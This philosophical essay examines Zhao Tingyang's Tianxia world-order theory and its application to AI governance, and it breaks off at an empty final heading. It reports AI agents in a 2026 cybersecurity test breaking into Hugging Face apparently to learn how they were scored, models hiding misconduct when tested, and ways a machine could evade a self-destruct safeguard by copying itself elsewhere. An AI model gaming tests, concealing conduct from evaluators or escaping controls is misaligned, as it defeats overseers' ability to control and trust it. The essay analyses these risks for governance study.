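# Zhao Tingyang's Tianxia system and the governance of artificial intelligence

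## What Zhao means by Tianxia

Tianxia (天下), literally "all under heaven", is an old Chinese word for the world. Zhao Tingyang, a political philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, uses it as the name of his theory of world order. His book *The Tianxia System* was published in Chinese in 2005 and became a bestseller. Two later books, *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance* (2019) and *All under Heaven* (2021), present the theory in English. Zhao argues that humanity needs a political institution for the world as a whole, and since 2018 he has cited advanced artificial intelligence as one reason. His model is the Zhou dynasty, which ruled part of what is now China from about 1046 to 256 BCE.

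### The Zhou order

About 3,000 years ago the Zhou, a tribe of fewer than 70,000 people, defeated the Shang, who numbered more than a million. The Zhou then led about a thousand tribes with different cultures, some much larger than their own. They could not control so many people by force. In *A Political Philosophy of World*, Zhao (2008) credits their leaders, above all the Duke of Zhou, with seeing that they needed an order the other peoples would have their own reasons to accept.

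The result was a network in which a king, the Son of Heaven, governed a royal territory and presided over many smaller domains, each with its own economy and customs. The centre managed shared resources such as the great rivers, judged disputes between domains, decided whether a domain's ruler was legitimate, and could march against a domain that broke the common law. People could move freely between domains. Zhao stresses that the centre's strength was limited. The royal territory was only about twice the size of a large domain, and the king had six divisions of troops while a large domain had three, so two large domains together could match him.

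The Zhou king also had to rule morally to keep his position. The Shang had treated heaven's favour as their own clan's property. In Zhao's account, as summarised in Zarrow's (2025) review of *All under Heaven*, the Zhou turned it into a mandate that a king lost if he abused his power. Revolt against him then became legitimate. Zhao reckons that the system lasted about 800 years, declining for the last 500, until the Qin conquest of 221 BCE. The limits that kept the king from becoming a tyrant also left him too weak to restrain ambitious domains, and Zhao accepts that a modern version would need a better design.

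Zhao offers all this as philosophy. Historians doubt much of it, and critics such as Hopwood-Phillips (2025), in *Why “All Under Heaven” is Wrong*, see a claim to Chinese supremacy behind it. *Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, records a discussion at the Free University of Berlin in November 2019, where the philosopher Sun Xiangchen objected that the Zhou had never realised the ideal. Zhao answered that what Zhou history was really like matters little to the theory. He said that the concept came from the Zhou but the theory is his own invention. This answer protects the theory from the historians' objections, but it also means that Zhao cannot use Zhou history as proof that the theory would work.

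### The "non-world" and the ontology of coexistence

Tianxia has three layers of meaning for Zhao: the land under the sky, the shared will of the peoples who live on it, and a political institution that gives them a common order. Only the land exists so far. Zhao (2009) therefore calls the present globe a "non-world" in *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*. Governments represent states, and international bodies give governments a place to bargain, but no institution represents the whole world. Zhao thinks a failed world, in which no country can succeed for long, is a deeper problem than the failed states that worry American foreign policymakers.

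Zhao overstates the case when he says that international organisations cannot overcome any serious conflict of interests. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although no higher authority forced them to. A weaker version of his complaint is consistent with this example. Such agreements hold as long as each government sees a benefit to itself, and nobody is responsible for acting when governments do not.

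Zhao bases his remedy on the claim that cooperation comes before conflict in human life. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, started his account of politics from individuals who have good reason to fear one another. In *Alles unter dem Himmel*, the German edition of his main book, Zhao (2020) compares him with Xunzi, a Confucian thinker of the third century BCE. Xunzi observed that a human being alone is weaker than an ox or a horse and survives only in a group. On this view, people start to fight once cooperation has produced something worth fighting over. Zhao concludes that coexistence is the precondition of existence, meaning that people and things exist only with others and that relations make them what they are. He calls this the ontology of coexistence, where ontology is the philosophical study of what exists and on what terms.

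This does not yet make the world the first unit of politics, because Xunzi's group may have enemies. Zhao himself describes the original human condition as solidarity within the group and struggle outside it. He therefore needs a further premise, found in several ancient writers, that order in any political body depends on order in the larger bodies that contain it. Lü Buwei, a chief minister of the state of Qin, wrote that no state is safe when the world is in disorder, and no family survives when its state is in turmoil. If so, security at each level depends on the level above, up to a body with nothing outside it. Zhao describes Western political thought as building from individuals through communities to nation-states, stopping one level short of the world.

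The premise is empirical and has exceptions, such as Switzerland, which stayed out of both world wars. But it fits the present better than antiquity. A financial crash or a new virus now reaches nearly every country, whereas the Zhou could not have known about most of the planet.

### Three constitutional concepts

Zhao builds the new system on three concepts he calls constitutional. He defines them most plainly in an interview with the sociologist Sari Hanafi, published as *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (Hanafi, 2024).

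Internalization means bringing every nation into one shared system, with no outsiders. Zhao expects this to end negative externalities, the harms that one party imposes on others. The Asian Review of Books, in its review of *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance*, draws a parallel with Sussex and Kent, two English counties that nobody expects to go to war because both have long belonged to something larger. Zhao writes in that book that for such a system to hold together, joining must bring more than staying outside, members must depend on one another, and common undertakings must benefit them all. Members can remain different. He prefers "compatibility" to "harmony" as a translation of the Chinese ideal, and likes an ancient comparison with soup, which needs different ingredients because nobody would drink water seasoned with more water.

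Membership alone will not stop members from harming each other. A factory can poison a town downstream even when both are in the same country, but because they share a country, the town can take the factory to court. Internalization therefore depends on the institutions that come with it.

Under relational rationality, a party should reduce mutual hostility before seeking its own exclusive gain. Zhao keeps ordinary self-interest as one part of reason but argues that it defeats itself when it comes first. He supports this with an imitation test in *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?* In the test, players in Hobbes's state of nature each seek the greatest gain and are free to copy whatever works for the others. Inventors of successful strategies soon lose their advantage, and eventually all the players know all the strategies. Once everyone practises aggression,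 aggressors face retaliation, whereas a strategy of letting others live remains beneficial however many adopt it. Zhao counts a strategy as rational only if it still works when everyone has copied it.

In the Berlin debates, Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher at Kassel, asked what relational rationality adds to existing theories. David Gauthier had already argued that a purely self-interested person does best to accept limits on the pursuit of gain, because others will refuse to cooperate with anyone who does not. Zhao replied that relational rationality rules out mutual ruin and winner-takes-all results, and that full trust creates benefits that careful bargaining never does. His example was Chinese villagers who used to help each other build houses and bring in the harvest without keeping accounts.

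Stefan Gosepath, of the Free University, raised a harder problem: a party strong enough to dominate the rest for a long time has little retaliation to fear, and may rationally go on dominating. Zhao agreed about the danger. He said that ethics exists only in a society where everyone is weak, and that humanity is lucky that everyone is. This concedes a great deal, because the imitation test gives a player a reason for restraint only if others can copy it and retaliate.

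The last of the three concepts, Confucian improvement, comes from a saying of Confucius that a good person who wishes to be established helps others to be established. Zhao turns the saying into the condition that one party improves if and only if all the others do. He offers it as a stronger standard than Pareto improvement in economics, which requires only that a change make at least one party better off and none worse off.

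### A worked example

In an invented example, two countries each start with a welfare of 4, written (4, 4). A trade deal that takes them to (9, 4) is a Pareto improvement, because the first country gains and the second loses nothing. It is not a Confucian improvement, because the second country does not gain. A deal that takes them to (6, 5) is both a Pareto and a Confucian improvement, because both countries gain.

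Zhao intends the idea as more than a test for single deals. In his 2008 formulation, X gains only if Y gains and loses only if Y loses. X's best way to improve its own position is then to help Y improve. Institutions built on this principle would make the move to (9, 4) unavailable from the start.

The condition puts no limit on inequality. A move from (4, 4) to (14, 5) passes because both countries gain, even though it opens a gap of nine between them. The condition can also rule out a later move that would close the gap. Moving from (14, 5) to (10, 10) would make the countries equal again and raise their total from 19 to 20, but it fails the condition because the first country loses.

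Gosepath and Pfannkuche pressed this point in Berlin. Gosepath said that the principle does not secure equal gains or equal welfare, and Pfannkuche observed that even a slave society can make Pareto improvements. In Zhao and colleagues' account of the exchange, Zhao granted that his principle does not guarantee a fully just or equal society. He defended it as better than the alternatives economists offer and warned that pursuing equality in everything would be more than the world can bear. His answer is consistent, but some very unequal bargains still count as improvements under his principle.

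A change also fails if any party gains nothing from it. The move to (9, 4) fails because the second country's payoff stays at 4. In a world of 190 countries, a measure that helped 189 and left one unchanged would fail for the same reason. The first country could compensate the second by transferring one unit of its gain, which would turn (9, 4) into (8, 5), and the change would pass. But a transfer of a tenth of a unit would pass too, so the countries would have to bargain over the amount, and bargaining between national interests is what Zhao dislikes about the present order.

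Somebody must also decide what counts as a gain and what baseline to measure it from. Luise Müller, a legal and political theorist at Dresden, raised this with Zhao in Berlin. He answered with a general argument that anyone who wants to continue existing among others must put mutual safety first, and that mutual safety requires Confucian improvement. He admitted that this was pure theory and that no practical strategy follows from it.

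### Empire, the United Nations and Kant

Zhao defines an empire as one nation ruling others for its own benefit. Even an empire that covered the globe, in his view, would hold only the land, without the consent of the people on it. He also criticises empires for spreading their own values and then calling them universal because they have spread. In *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance*, quoted by the Asian Review of Books, he writes that "universality is a precondition for universalization", meaning that a value must be good for everyone before anyone has grounds to spread it. In *Tianxia*, Zhao and Debray discuss whether a Tianxia system would simply put China in America's place. Zhao answers that it would have no king, because "the system itself is king", and compares it to Switzerland, where cantons with different languages share a centre that does little more than coordinate.

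Zhao objects that the United Nations has no power over the states that compose it. He calls it "an agora without a polis", a public square for debate with no city around it. He would leave the states in place and add a layer above them, with a world constitution. This layer would handle global matters such as nuclear weapons, climate change, global finance and artificial intelligence, while states would keep control of their domestic affairs. In Berlin he denied that this amounts to a world state. Yet in 2009 he had faulted the United Nations for being far from a world government, and a body that can overrule states on war and finance would hold some of a world government's most important powers. He has explained the purpose of this layer much more fully than how it would make a large state obey.

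Zhao takes Immanuel Kant more seriously than any other rival. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a federation of free states, each with a republican constitution, that would renounce war with one another. Zhao told his Berlin audience that he had long believed in this theory but gave it up when he decided it could not answer Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist who predicted in the 1990s that future conflicts would be between civilizations. Zhao argues that a Kantian peace works only among states with similar values, religions and political systems, so it fails among states that differ in these ways, where the danger is greatest.

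This is partly unfair to Kant, who did not require a common religion and expected differences of language and faith to persist. He did require each member of his federation to have a republican constitution, and his real disagreement with Zhao is over this condition of entry. Zhao's system would admit states of any constitution or creed that can live at peace with the others, and would rely on shared institutions to make peace benefit them.

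## Why Zhao thinks self-aware AI is the danger

Zhao first wrote about artificial intelligence in a long 2018 essay. Jeffrey Ding devoted a whole issue of his newsletter of translations from Chinese to it, under the title *The Bostrom of China?* The title compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risks of very powerful AI to a wide public. Zhao's essay named four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people losing their need for one another, and AI weapons. He distinguished these from superintelligence, which he thought could end human existence.

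Zhao (2019) then argued in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that the danger lies in a machine's awareness of itself, not in its capacity. He set out four safety conditions in a 2021 English essay and published a short book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2022. Zhou, in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, explains that the title refers to the arrival of super-AI, which would be a new myth for machines and an elegy for human beings.

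Nearly all of this predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Zhao returned to the subject in June 2026, when he recommended a book on superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University. In a comment printed in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he praised the book but added that every response to superintelligence has shortcomings and may prove ineffective. He hoped that time would wait for humanity.

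### Ability, reflection and Gödel

Zhao thinks people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful it becomes, so he does not see ability in itself as a threat. Machines have always outdone people at the jobs they were built for, which is why people build them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that can beat any human at the board game Go, endangers nobody, and Zhao would count even a robot that could do every kind of work as a new source of labour.

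Zhao defines self-awareness as two abilities, which Qin Zizhong (2022) quotes from the 2019 paper in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The Mind and Limits of Artificial Intelligence"). A conscious mind can make anything an object of thought by expressing it. It can also do this with its own thinking, and so learn what rules it follows and what their limits are. A machine with both abilities could judge the rules its makers gave it and write new ones. According to Zhou's summary of the book, it could then change its own programs and society's norms to suit itself. If it had its own language, as flexible as a human one, it could reinterpret every program it ran on.

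Zhao does not expect machines to become self-aware merely by improving. Fish and reptiles became very well adapted without becoming reflective, and he thinks computers will also remain unreflective unless scientists build reflection into them. He supports this with a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. Gödel gave every statement and proof in such a system a code number, so that some statements about numbers could also be read as statements about proofs. He then constructed a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Zhao takes the lesson to be that a system reflects on itself only when someone outside makes it do so, as Gödel did with arithmetic.

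Gödel's theorem supports the opposite conclusion. Gödel showed that ordinary statements about numbers, with nothing added to arithmetic, can describe the system's own proofs. Computer science has a matching result. In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own code and compute with it, and programmers now routinely write self-modifying programs. If reflection means only this kind of self-reference, machines have had it for decades, but Gödel's theorem has no bearing on reflection in the sense of inner awareness. Jiang (2019), writing in the same journal as Zhao, argued that philosophers must separate intelligence from consciousness before they can say what they are disputing.

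Zhao's argument from language has a similar problem. He observes that a natural language can describe itself, since people write dictionaries and grammars in the language they explain, and infers that a machine able to converse at a human level would have the capacity for awareness. Today's language models explain grammar, define words and discuss their own instructions. Zhao must either count them as self-aware or accept that command of a self-describing language is not enough for self-awareness.

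### The case against giving AI human values

Zhao thinks giving powerful AI human values would make it more dangerous, though many researchers hope it would make AI safe. His reason is that people are the most dangerous creatures on earth and fight over their desires and values. Since human values conflict, a machine that learned one set would oppose the people who held another. Machines with emotions and loyalties would also become new parties to existing conflicts. He also expects that a free super-AI would delete any moral code that served humans but harmed the AI itself, as people delete a computer virus.

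If super-AI ever emerges, Zhao hopes it will have no desires or values. He compares such a mind to the Buddha nature and recalls the Monkey King of the classic novel *Journey to the West*. The gods still feared the Monkey King when they had him locked under a mountain, and he stopped being a threat only when he attained Buddhahood.

His deletion argument is hard to reconcile with this hope. A machine would delete a code for the sake of something it wanted more, such as freedom, and Zhao's ideal machine wants nothing. If a machine does want things, whether it would delete the code depends on what it wants. One that already cared about people could foresee that deleting this care would lead it to harm them, so it would have a reason to keep it, much as a loving parent would refuse a pill that removed the love. Zhao pictures values as a layer over a self with other interests, and his argument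 is a good one against values of that kind.

Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also distrusts imposed rules but draws the opposite conclusion. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argues that superintelligence may become self-aware and should therefore develop its own empathy, altruism and moral intuition. Zhao could reply that empathy is partial, and that a machine moved by one group's suffering might turn against the group it blamed.

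Zhao's worry about what machines learn from people still holds, but his remedy of leaving values out is no longer possible for language models. In Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"), Zeng tells the commentator Peng Fei that records of human misconduct fill the internet and that a superintelligence will inevitably learn from them. Developers train language models on human writing, so a model absorbs human desires and hatreds before anyone chooses which values to teach it.

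A machine could also do harm without malice. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's summary, Yang's book identifies the greatest threat as "autonomous logic", in which a system that pursued a human goal without limit could wreck civilization. Zhao's remedy guards against cruelty, which needs a motive, but not against a machine that follows a badly chosen instruction to the end.

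### Shengsheng as a limit on technology

Zhao bases his objection to super-AI partly on a forecast of how it would behave and partly on shengsheng (生生), a term from the ancient *Book of Changes* that means roughly the continuing and flourishing of life. He notes that the same book credits early inventors with fishing nets, farm tools, houses and boats, most of them means of staying alive. He concludes that people invent things to secure a future, so an invention that could abolish the future defeats the purpose of inventing. He therefore argues that nobody should develop a technology capable of destroying the species or its civilization, whatever else it offers, because people should not gamble with human existence.

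Taken literally, the rule covers too much. Zhao would no doubt agree that it bans nuclear weapons, but it also bans any branch of biology that could produce a sufficiently deadly virus. Zhao does not say how likely the catastrophe must be before the ban applies. He also does not say what to do when refusing a technology carries its own risk of extinction, as it would if nuclear-armed rockets were the only way to deflect an asteroid.

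Super-AI fits the rule better than these examples because Zhao thinks that even under a benevolent one, people would survive but lose something essential, the power to decide their own future. The machine would still be humanity's ruler. He contrasts creating a super-AI with the biblical creation. God could safely give his creatures free will because he remained far stronger than they were, whereas humans would be giving free will to something stronger than themselves.

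### The four safety conditions

In 2021 Zhao listed four conditions for humans and super-AI to coexist:

1. Humans and AI must not compete for the means of survival. Both therefore need an almost unlimited supply of energy, for instance from nuclear fusion or highly efficient solar power.
2. The AI must contain a self-destruct program, which Zhao calls the "Gödelian Program Detonator". Any attempt by the AI to change or delete its programming, including the detonator, would set it off.
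3. People must assume that no such program is certain to work. A self-reflective AI might crack it. A deranged one might destroy itself on purpose after humanity had come to depend on it, which could throw civilization back to pre-modern conditions.
4. Developers must not build all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection. Zhao calls this the only sure protection.

The energy supply and the detonator were meant to secure coexistence with a super-AI, but if everyone obeyed the ban, there would be no super-AI to coexist with. The measures other than the ban make more sense as a fallback in case somebody breaks it. Wang and Ma reject the ban's premise in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, drawing on evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that people and conscious machines could form a harmonious society. Zhao's best answer to them is his point about benevolent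 rulers, since a harmonious society can still have a ruler.

The energy condition is a weak fallback by Zhao's own reasoning. He argues in the same essay that abundance will not end human conflict, because power and status are worth having only while others lack them. A super-AI that prized its freedom would want control over its own operation, and no amount of fusion power would settle a dispute over that control.

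Zhao's detonator proposal again relies on Gödel. He reasons that since every system contains something it cannot resolve, designers might hide a self-destruct program where even a self-reflective machine could not defuse it. But a machine can delete a program without proving anything about it, and it can adopt a statement it cannot prove as a new axiom.

Computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot work out, is more relevant to the detonator but supports it no better. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) extended this to argue that no program can determine, for every possible AI, whether running it would harm people. A detonator that had to recognise every harmful plan would face the same limit. Zhao's has an easier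 task, because it could go off at any attempt to write to a protected part of the memory, harmful or not. Engineers could build such a detonator, but it would not stop a machine that left the protected memory alone and wrote a copy of itself, without the detonator, on another computer.

Zhao called the detonator a philosophical fancy and said that realising it would depend on science. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, discusses a "Gödel bomb", apparently the same device, and reports that its proposer has abandoned it. Yang instead proposes that a superintelligence treat human beings as ends, so that it would shut itself down when told to, without arguing or making copies of itself. Zhao's deletion argument applies to this proposal, because obeying the principle would end the machine's existence.

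### Qin's objection

Without the detonator, safety depends entirely on the ban on self-reflective AI, and enforcing that ban requires a way to recognise such AI. Qin, who teaches at Hainan University, accepts most of Zhao's account of self-awareness but objects that Zhao shows neither how a machine would acquire it nor how anyone could test for it. Qin does not think the Turing test can provide such a test. A machine passes it by fooling a questioner in conversation, so it rewards deception and does not measure self-awareness.

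Qin's own test measures how a machine weighs damage to itself against success at its task. He imagines a robot forest ranger whose actions score from 0 to 10 for the goal and from −10 to 0 for harm to the robot. One action scores 10 for the goal but wrecks the robot's program, for a total of 0. Another scores 6 for the goal and −1 for harm, and a third scores 5 and 0. A robot that always picks the first action shows no self-awareness. Suppose instead it learns through unsupervised training to avoid that action, and at the next step prefers a result of 5 with no damage to a result of 8 with damage of 3. Both total 5, so the preference shows that the robot gives its own condition some weight. If it also chooses as an ordinary person would, it passes the test.

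The problem with Qin's test is that the designers rank the robot's parts for it at the start, with its program above its body and its body above its arms. A robot vacuum cleaner makes a similar trade when it returns to its charger before the battery runs out, and hardly anyone would call it self-aware. The test detects self-protection, while Zhao fears a machine that examines and rewrites its own rules. Behavioural tests in general have another weakness, which Zeng mentions in his conversation with Peng: some models hide misconduct when they recognise that they are being tested. Qin's replacement therefore fails, though his objection to Zhao is still sound.

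### Creativity and harm in 2026

Zhao wrote in 2021 that AI calculates very efficiently but cannot create or invent rules. For example, he said a computer asked for the last digit of pi would calculate forever, while a person would set the question aside. Current chatbots, however, answer that pi has no last digit.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a more serious test. Zhao expected that AI would one day be able to answer questions about it, but he argued that this would not count as thinking, because humans had already done the thinking and the machine would only compute. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. Mathematicians had posed the problem and built the theory around it, but in more than 160 years none of them had found a proof that a machine could reproduce. Zhao could still say that a proof follows rules people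 laid down, and that creating means changing the rules, as the inventors of non-Euclidean geometry did, but very few human mathematicians have ever created anything by that standard.

His case depends more on whether ability is harmless without self-awareness. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. This explanation does not require them to have an inner life. Capable systems pursued a narrow aim and did something their developer had not authorised, which is hard to reconcile with Zhao's assurance that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness.

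People can also do great harm with a machine that stays under control. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not the machine ever goes rogue. Zhao comes close to agreeing. In his 2021 essay, he warns that a small class might keep longer lives and enhanced intelligence for itself, and that the resulting wars could destroy humanity before any super-AI came to rule. He blames politics, not technology. But a technology that makes such wars more likely is dangerous in the sense relevant to shengsheng, even if it isn't aware of anything.

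Zhao might answer, correctly, that he was writing about threats to the species and that a break-in at one company is not one. But he expected humanity to survive powerful machines because people could control them, and he gives no reason why control that failed in a test should hold when the machines are stronger. He would do better to loosen his definition of self-awareness. The agents were trying to discover the rules by which others judged them, which is a step towards examining rules and replacing them. If self-awareness means being able to do this, with or without any inner experience, then Zhao was right to see it as the danger, and developers could test for it. But self-awareness would then be an ability like any other, which machines can have in degrees and may acquire through ordinary training. His ban would need a threshold, and it might already cover systems that companies have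 built.

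## Whether AI needs a world authority

A ban on self-reflective AI only works if somebody can enforce it everywhere. At the end of his 2021 essay, Zhao says he thinks ethics is too weak to do this, because moral criticism no longer affects capital, technology and political power once they unite behind a risky technology. He adds that capital and power can destroy an advanced civilization, though they could not destroy one that had only simple technology.

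Zhao concludes that the problem of technology is political. When each person, company or state chooses what is best for itself, the choices do not add up to what he calls collective rationality, meaning what is best for all together. He therefore wants a global constitution and a political system with the power to enforce it. The Tianxia system would provide both, and he describes limiting dangerous technologies as one of its most important uses.

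Zhao told China Daily in 2019 that technology would reduce nation states to local governments. If he is right, the Tianxia system would give legal form to a change already under way. So far, though, many governments are moving in the opposite direction. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026), in *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* ("The Rise of 'Sovereign AI' in the Global South and China's Cooperative Response"), describe how Brazil, Indonesia and others are building up AI under national control. Zhang and Chen argue that states must take charge of AI safety because AI changes fast and is hard to control. Zhao sees similar dangers but concludes that states are too small for the task.

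### A race between two states

A simple game with illustrative payoffs shows why Zhao distrusts separate choices. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race towards a very powerful AI or hold back. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by also showing restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, one of the failures that Zhao blames on individual rationality.

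If both states follow relational rationality, which puts reducing mutual harm first, both show restraint. But a state that follows it alone gets 0, the worst payoff in the table, while its rival gets 4. Each state therefore needs some assurance that the other will show restraint before it can safely follow Zhao's principle.

An authority could provide this assurance by imposing a penalty of 2 on any state that races. Racing alone would then bring a state 2 instead of 4, and racing together would bring each state −1 instead of 1. Restraint becomes the dominant strategy, because it brings 3 rather than 2 if the other state restrains and 0 rather than −1 if the other races. Any penalty above 1 works if the authority always catches a state that races. If it sometimes misses one, a penalty of 2 works only when the chance of catching it is more than half.

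The example supports Zhao's call for enforcement but not his explanation of why states need it. He says that the gap between individual and collective rationality proves every form of public choice inadequate, including democracy. Yet if the two states voted on creating the penalty, both would support it, since it would raise each state's payoff from 1 to 3. They already agree on the better outcome and lack only a guarantee, which self-interest gives them a reason to create. Hobbes argued for the state in much this way in 1651, and Zhao arrives at a similar remedy even though he rejects Hobbes's picture of human beings.

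### Treaty or Tianxia system

The penalty works no matter who imposes it. Two states could sign a treaty, inspect each other's data centres and agree to cut off a violator's supply of chips. The Montreal Protocol already uses this kind of penalty by barring its members from trading the banned chemicals with countries outside it.

States might even restrain themselves without a treaty if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each warns that it will race forever once the other has raced. A state that races first then gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Racing first therefore brings no expected advantage as long as there is at least a one-in-three chance, after each round, that another will follow. Zhao's imitation test relies on the same threat of retaliation.

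Super-AI is a hard case because the first state to build it might leave the loser unable to retaliate, so there would be no next round. The gain from racing alone might also be much larger. If it were 20 instead of 4, the penalty would have to exceed 17, and a state that had already won could probably refuse to accept it, so enforcement would have to come before any state finished building super-AI. An ordinary treaty is weak because members can usually leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A world constitution could forbid members to leave, but somebody would still have to stop a nuclear-armed state that left anyway.

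Zhao's idea of internalization suggests a different solution, in which the states share what they gain. If A and B pool their payoffs and split them equally, racing alone brings each of them 2. Each state then does better by restraining itself. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other state also restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. But a lone racer has to hand over 2 of its 4, the same amount it lost under the penalty. Zhao hopes that members of a shared system would depend on one another too much to refuse, but, as the Asian Review of Books observes, he does not propose "any specific way to run the world". Until he does, the race example supports the Tianxia system no more than any other arrangement that can make racing unattractive.

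The payoff of 4 for racing alone also depends on the state's belief that it can control what it builds. Zhao thinks nobody could control a super-AI, and a state that agreed with him would fear its own as much as its rival's and have no reason to build one. The race therefore continues partly because governments disagree about the danger. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) suggests that this disagreement may persist because countries and companies promote accounts of the risk that suit their own interests. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, sees this contest as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology and expects varied national approaches to lead to better coordination. That may be right for risks that societies can survive and learn from. An authority meant to prevent extinction would be most useful for restraining governments that underrate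 the danger, but those governments have the least reason to join it.

### Other Chinese scholars

Few scholars besides Zhao appear to have applied Tianxia to AI by name, in Chinese or English. Other Chinese proposals for governing AI mostly start from existing states and companies.

David Daokui Li and Shuyu Wu, both at Tsinghua, come closest to Zhao in ambition. They argue in *A Grand Global Collaboration* that humanity has created a new species, and that AI systems are forming a society of their own and are already self-aware. They hold that anything acting on autonomous objectives has subjective awareness, and they cite chatbots' pursuit of goals such as keeping users engaged or withholding harmful answers. Companies train chatbots to behave in these ways, so the examples do not meet this standard if the goals must be the machine's own, and if any goal is enough, the standard would also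 cover a chess program.

Li and Wu argue that AI could be dangerous without being aware. They expect it to gain control by becoming indispensable, as it takes over power grids, air traffic and military decisions until people can no longer manage without it. Competition speeds this up, because an army that deliberates for hours cannot match one that responds in seconds. They therefore propose an enforceable "Grand AI Constitution" that would set minimum safety requirements and ban the most dangerous kinds of AI. They also want a regular convention at which humanity would negotiate with AI as an equal.

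These two proposals conflict. Under the constitution, humanity would decide whether AI is altruistic or self-interested, and a party that designs another's character is not treating it as an equal. Zhao would object to the convention because he wants to prevent machines that could be humanity's equals from existing. Li and Wu cite the binding agreements on nuclear testing and proliferation that the United States and the Soviet Union reached during the Cold War as a precedent for cooperation. Those agreements show that rivals can accept limits without a government above them, so they are better evidence for a treaty than for Zhao's world authority.

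Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, doubts that central rules can keep up with AI. *分布式AI治理* ("Distributed AI Governance"; Jiang, 2025) reports that governments, companies and other bodies issued at least 200 sets of ethical principles between 2016 and mid-2022. The principles largely agreed, but little action followed. The European Union took three years and four months to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, and ChatGPT's release in the meantime upset the Act's assumptions. In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Jiang saw no real progress two years later.

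Her explanation is that regulators understand each use of AI less well than the people involved in it, have weaker incentives than developers, and make rules more slowly than the technology changes. People can also see more easily than before whether a rule will hurt them, so those who would lose do not accept it merely because society as a whole would gain. Zhao's Confucian improvement is meant to avoid this problem by requiring that everyone gain, but it is hard to see how a company would gain from a ban on its main product.

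Jiang proposes a network of many small communities of companies, engineers and users, each following rules its members have accepted and using technical tools to check compliance. She relies heavily on reputation, because an AI company needs many users. In early 2025 the Chinese company Tencent introduced terms that gave it permanent, free rights to whatever people uploaded to its Yuanbao chatbot. Users protested, and by 5 March, with no statement from the government, Tencent had revised the terms three times and apologised.

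Jiang's approach could work in the race example if customers can see what the racer is doing, since losing customers is also a penalty. Yuanbao's users could read its terms, but they could not have inspected a model that Tencent had not released, and a secret military project has no customers to lose. Jiang accepts that voluntary communities cannot handle military and national questions, and she wants public authorities to deal with the most serious harms. She also praises rules that respond to a problem once it has appeared and can be measured, but such rules would come too late to prevent the catastrophe Zhao fears.

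Her point about speed is still a serious objection to Zhao, because a constitution for about 190 countries would probably take longer than a law for 27. He could answer that banning one kind of machine requires less knowledge than regulating every use of AI, but inspectors would still need the test that Qin found missing.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Tang Shiqi of Peking University and Song Guoyou of Fudan doubt that the great powers can make even an ordinary bargain at present. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published their discussion, and Tracking People's Daily translated it in *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. Xue says that countries reached a consensus on climate change when relations were better, whereas AI has advanced amid growing rivalry, so the leading countries meet as competitors. Song adds that countries that have not yet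 felt AI's effects have little interest in governing it, and that large companies resist rules led by governments.

Tang objects that AI is hard to inspect. Officials can observe trade or a changing climate, he says, but AI consists of computing power, algorithms, data and models, and so offers no clear "governance anchor point". If he is right, an authority might catch fewer than half of the racers, and the penalty of 2 would fail. He is right about algorithms and data, which people can copy and hide. But computing power is easier to inspect, because training the largest models takes buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could look for those, although they would miss smaller systems.

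All three scholars support a framework centred on the United Nations, beginning with a few areas of cooperation such as medical AI, disaster relief and joint control of military AI. Rivals would find it hard to begin with military AI, because that is where they have the most to hide. The scholars' doubts weaken the case for Zhao's plan even more than the case for a treaty, since states would need more trust to accept a common constitution than to sign an agreement they could leave. Zhao could reply that this lack of trust is why the world needs a new institution, but states that distrust one another would have to create it.

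### The Chinese government's approach

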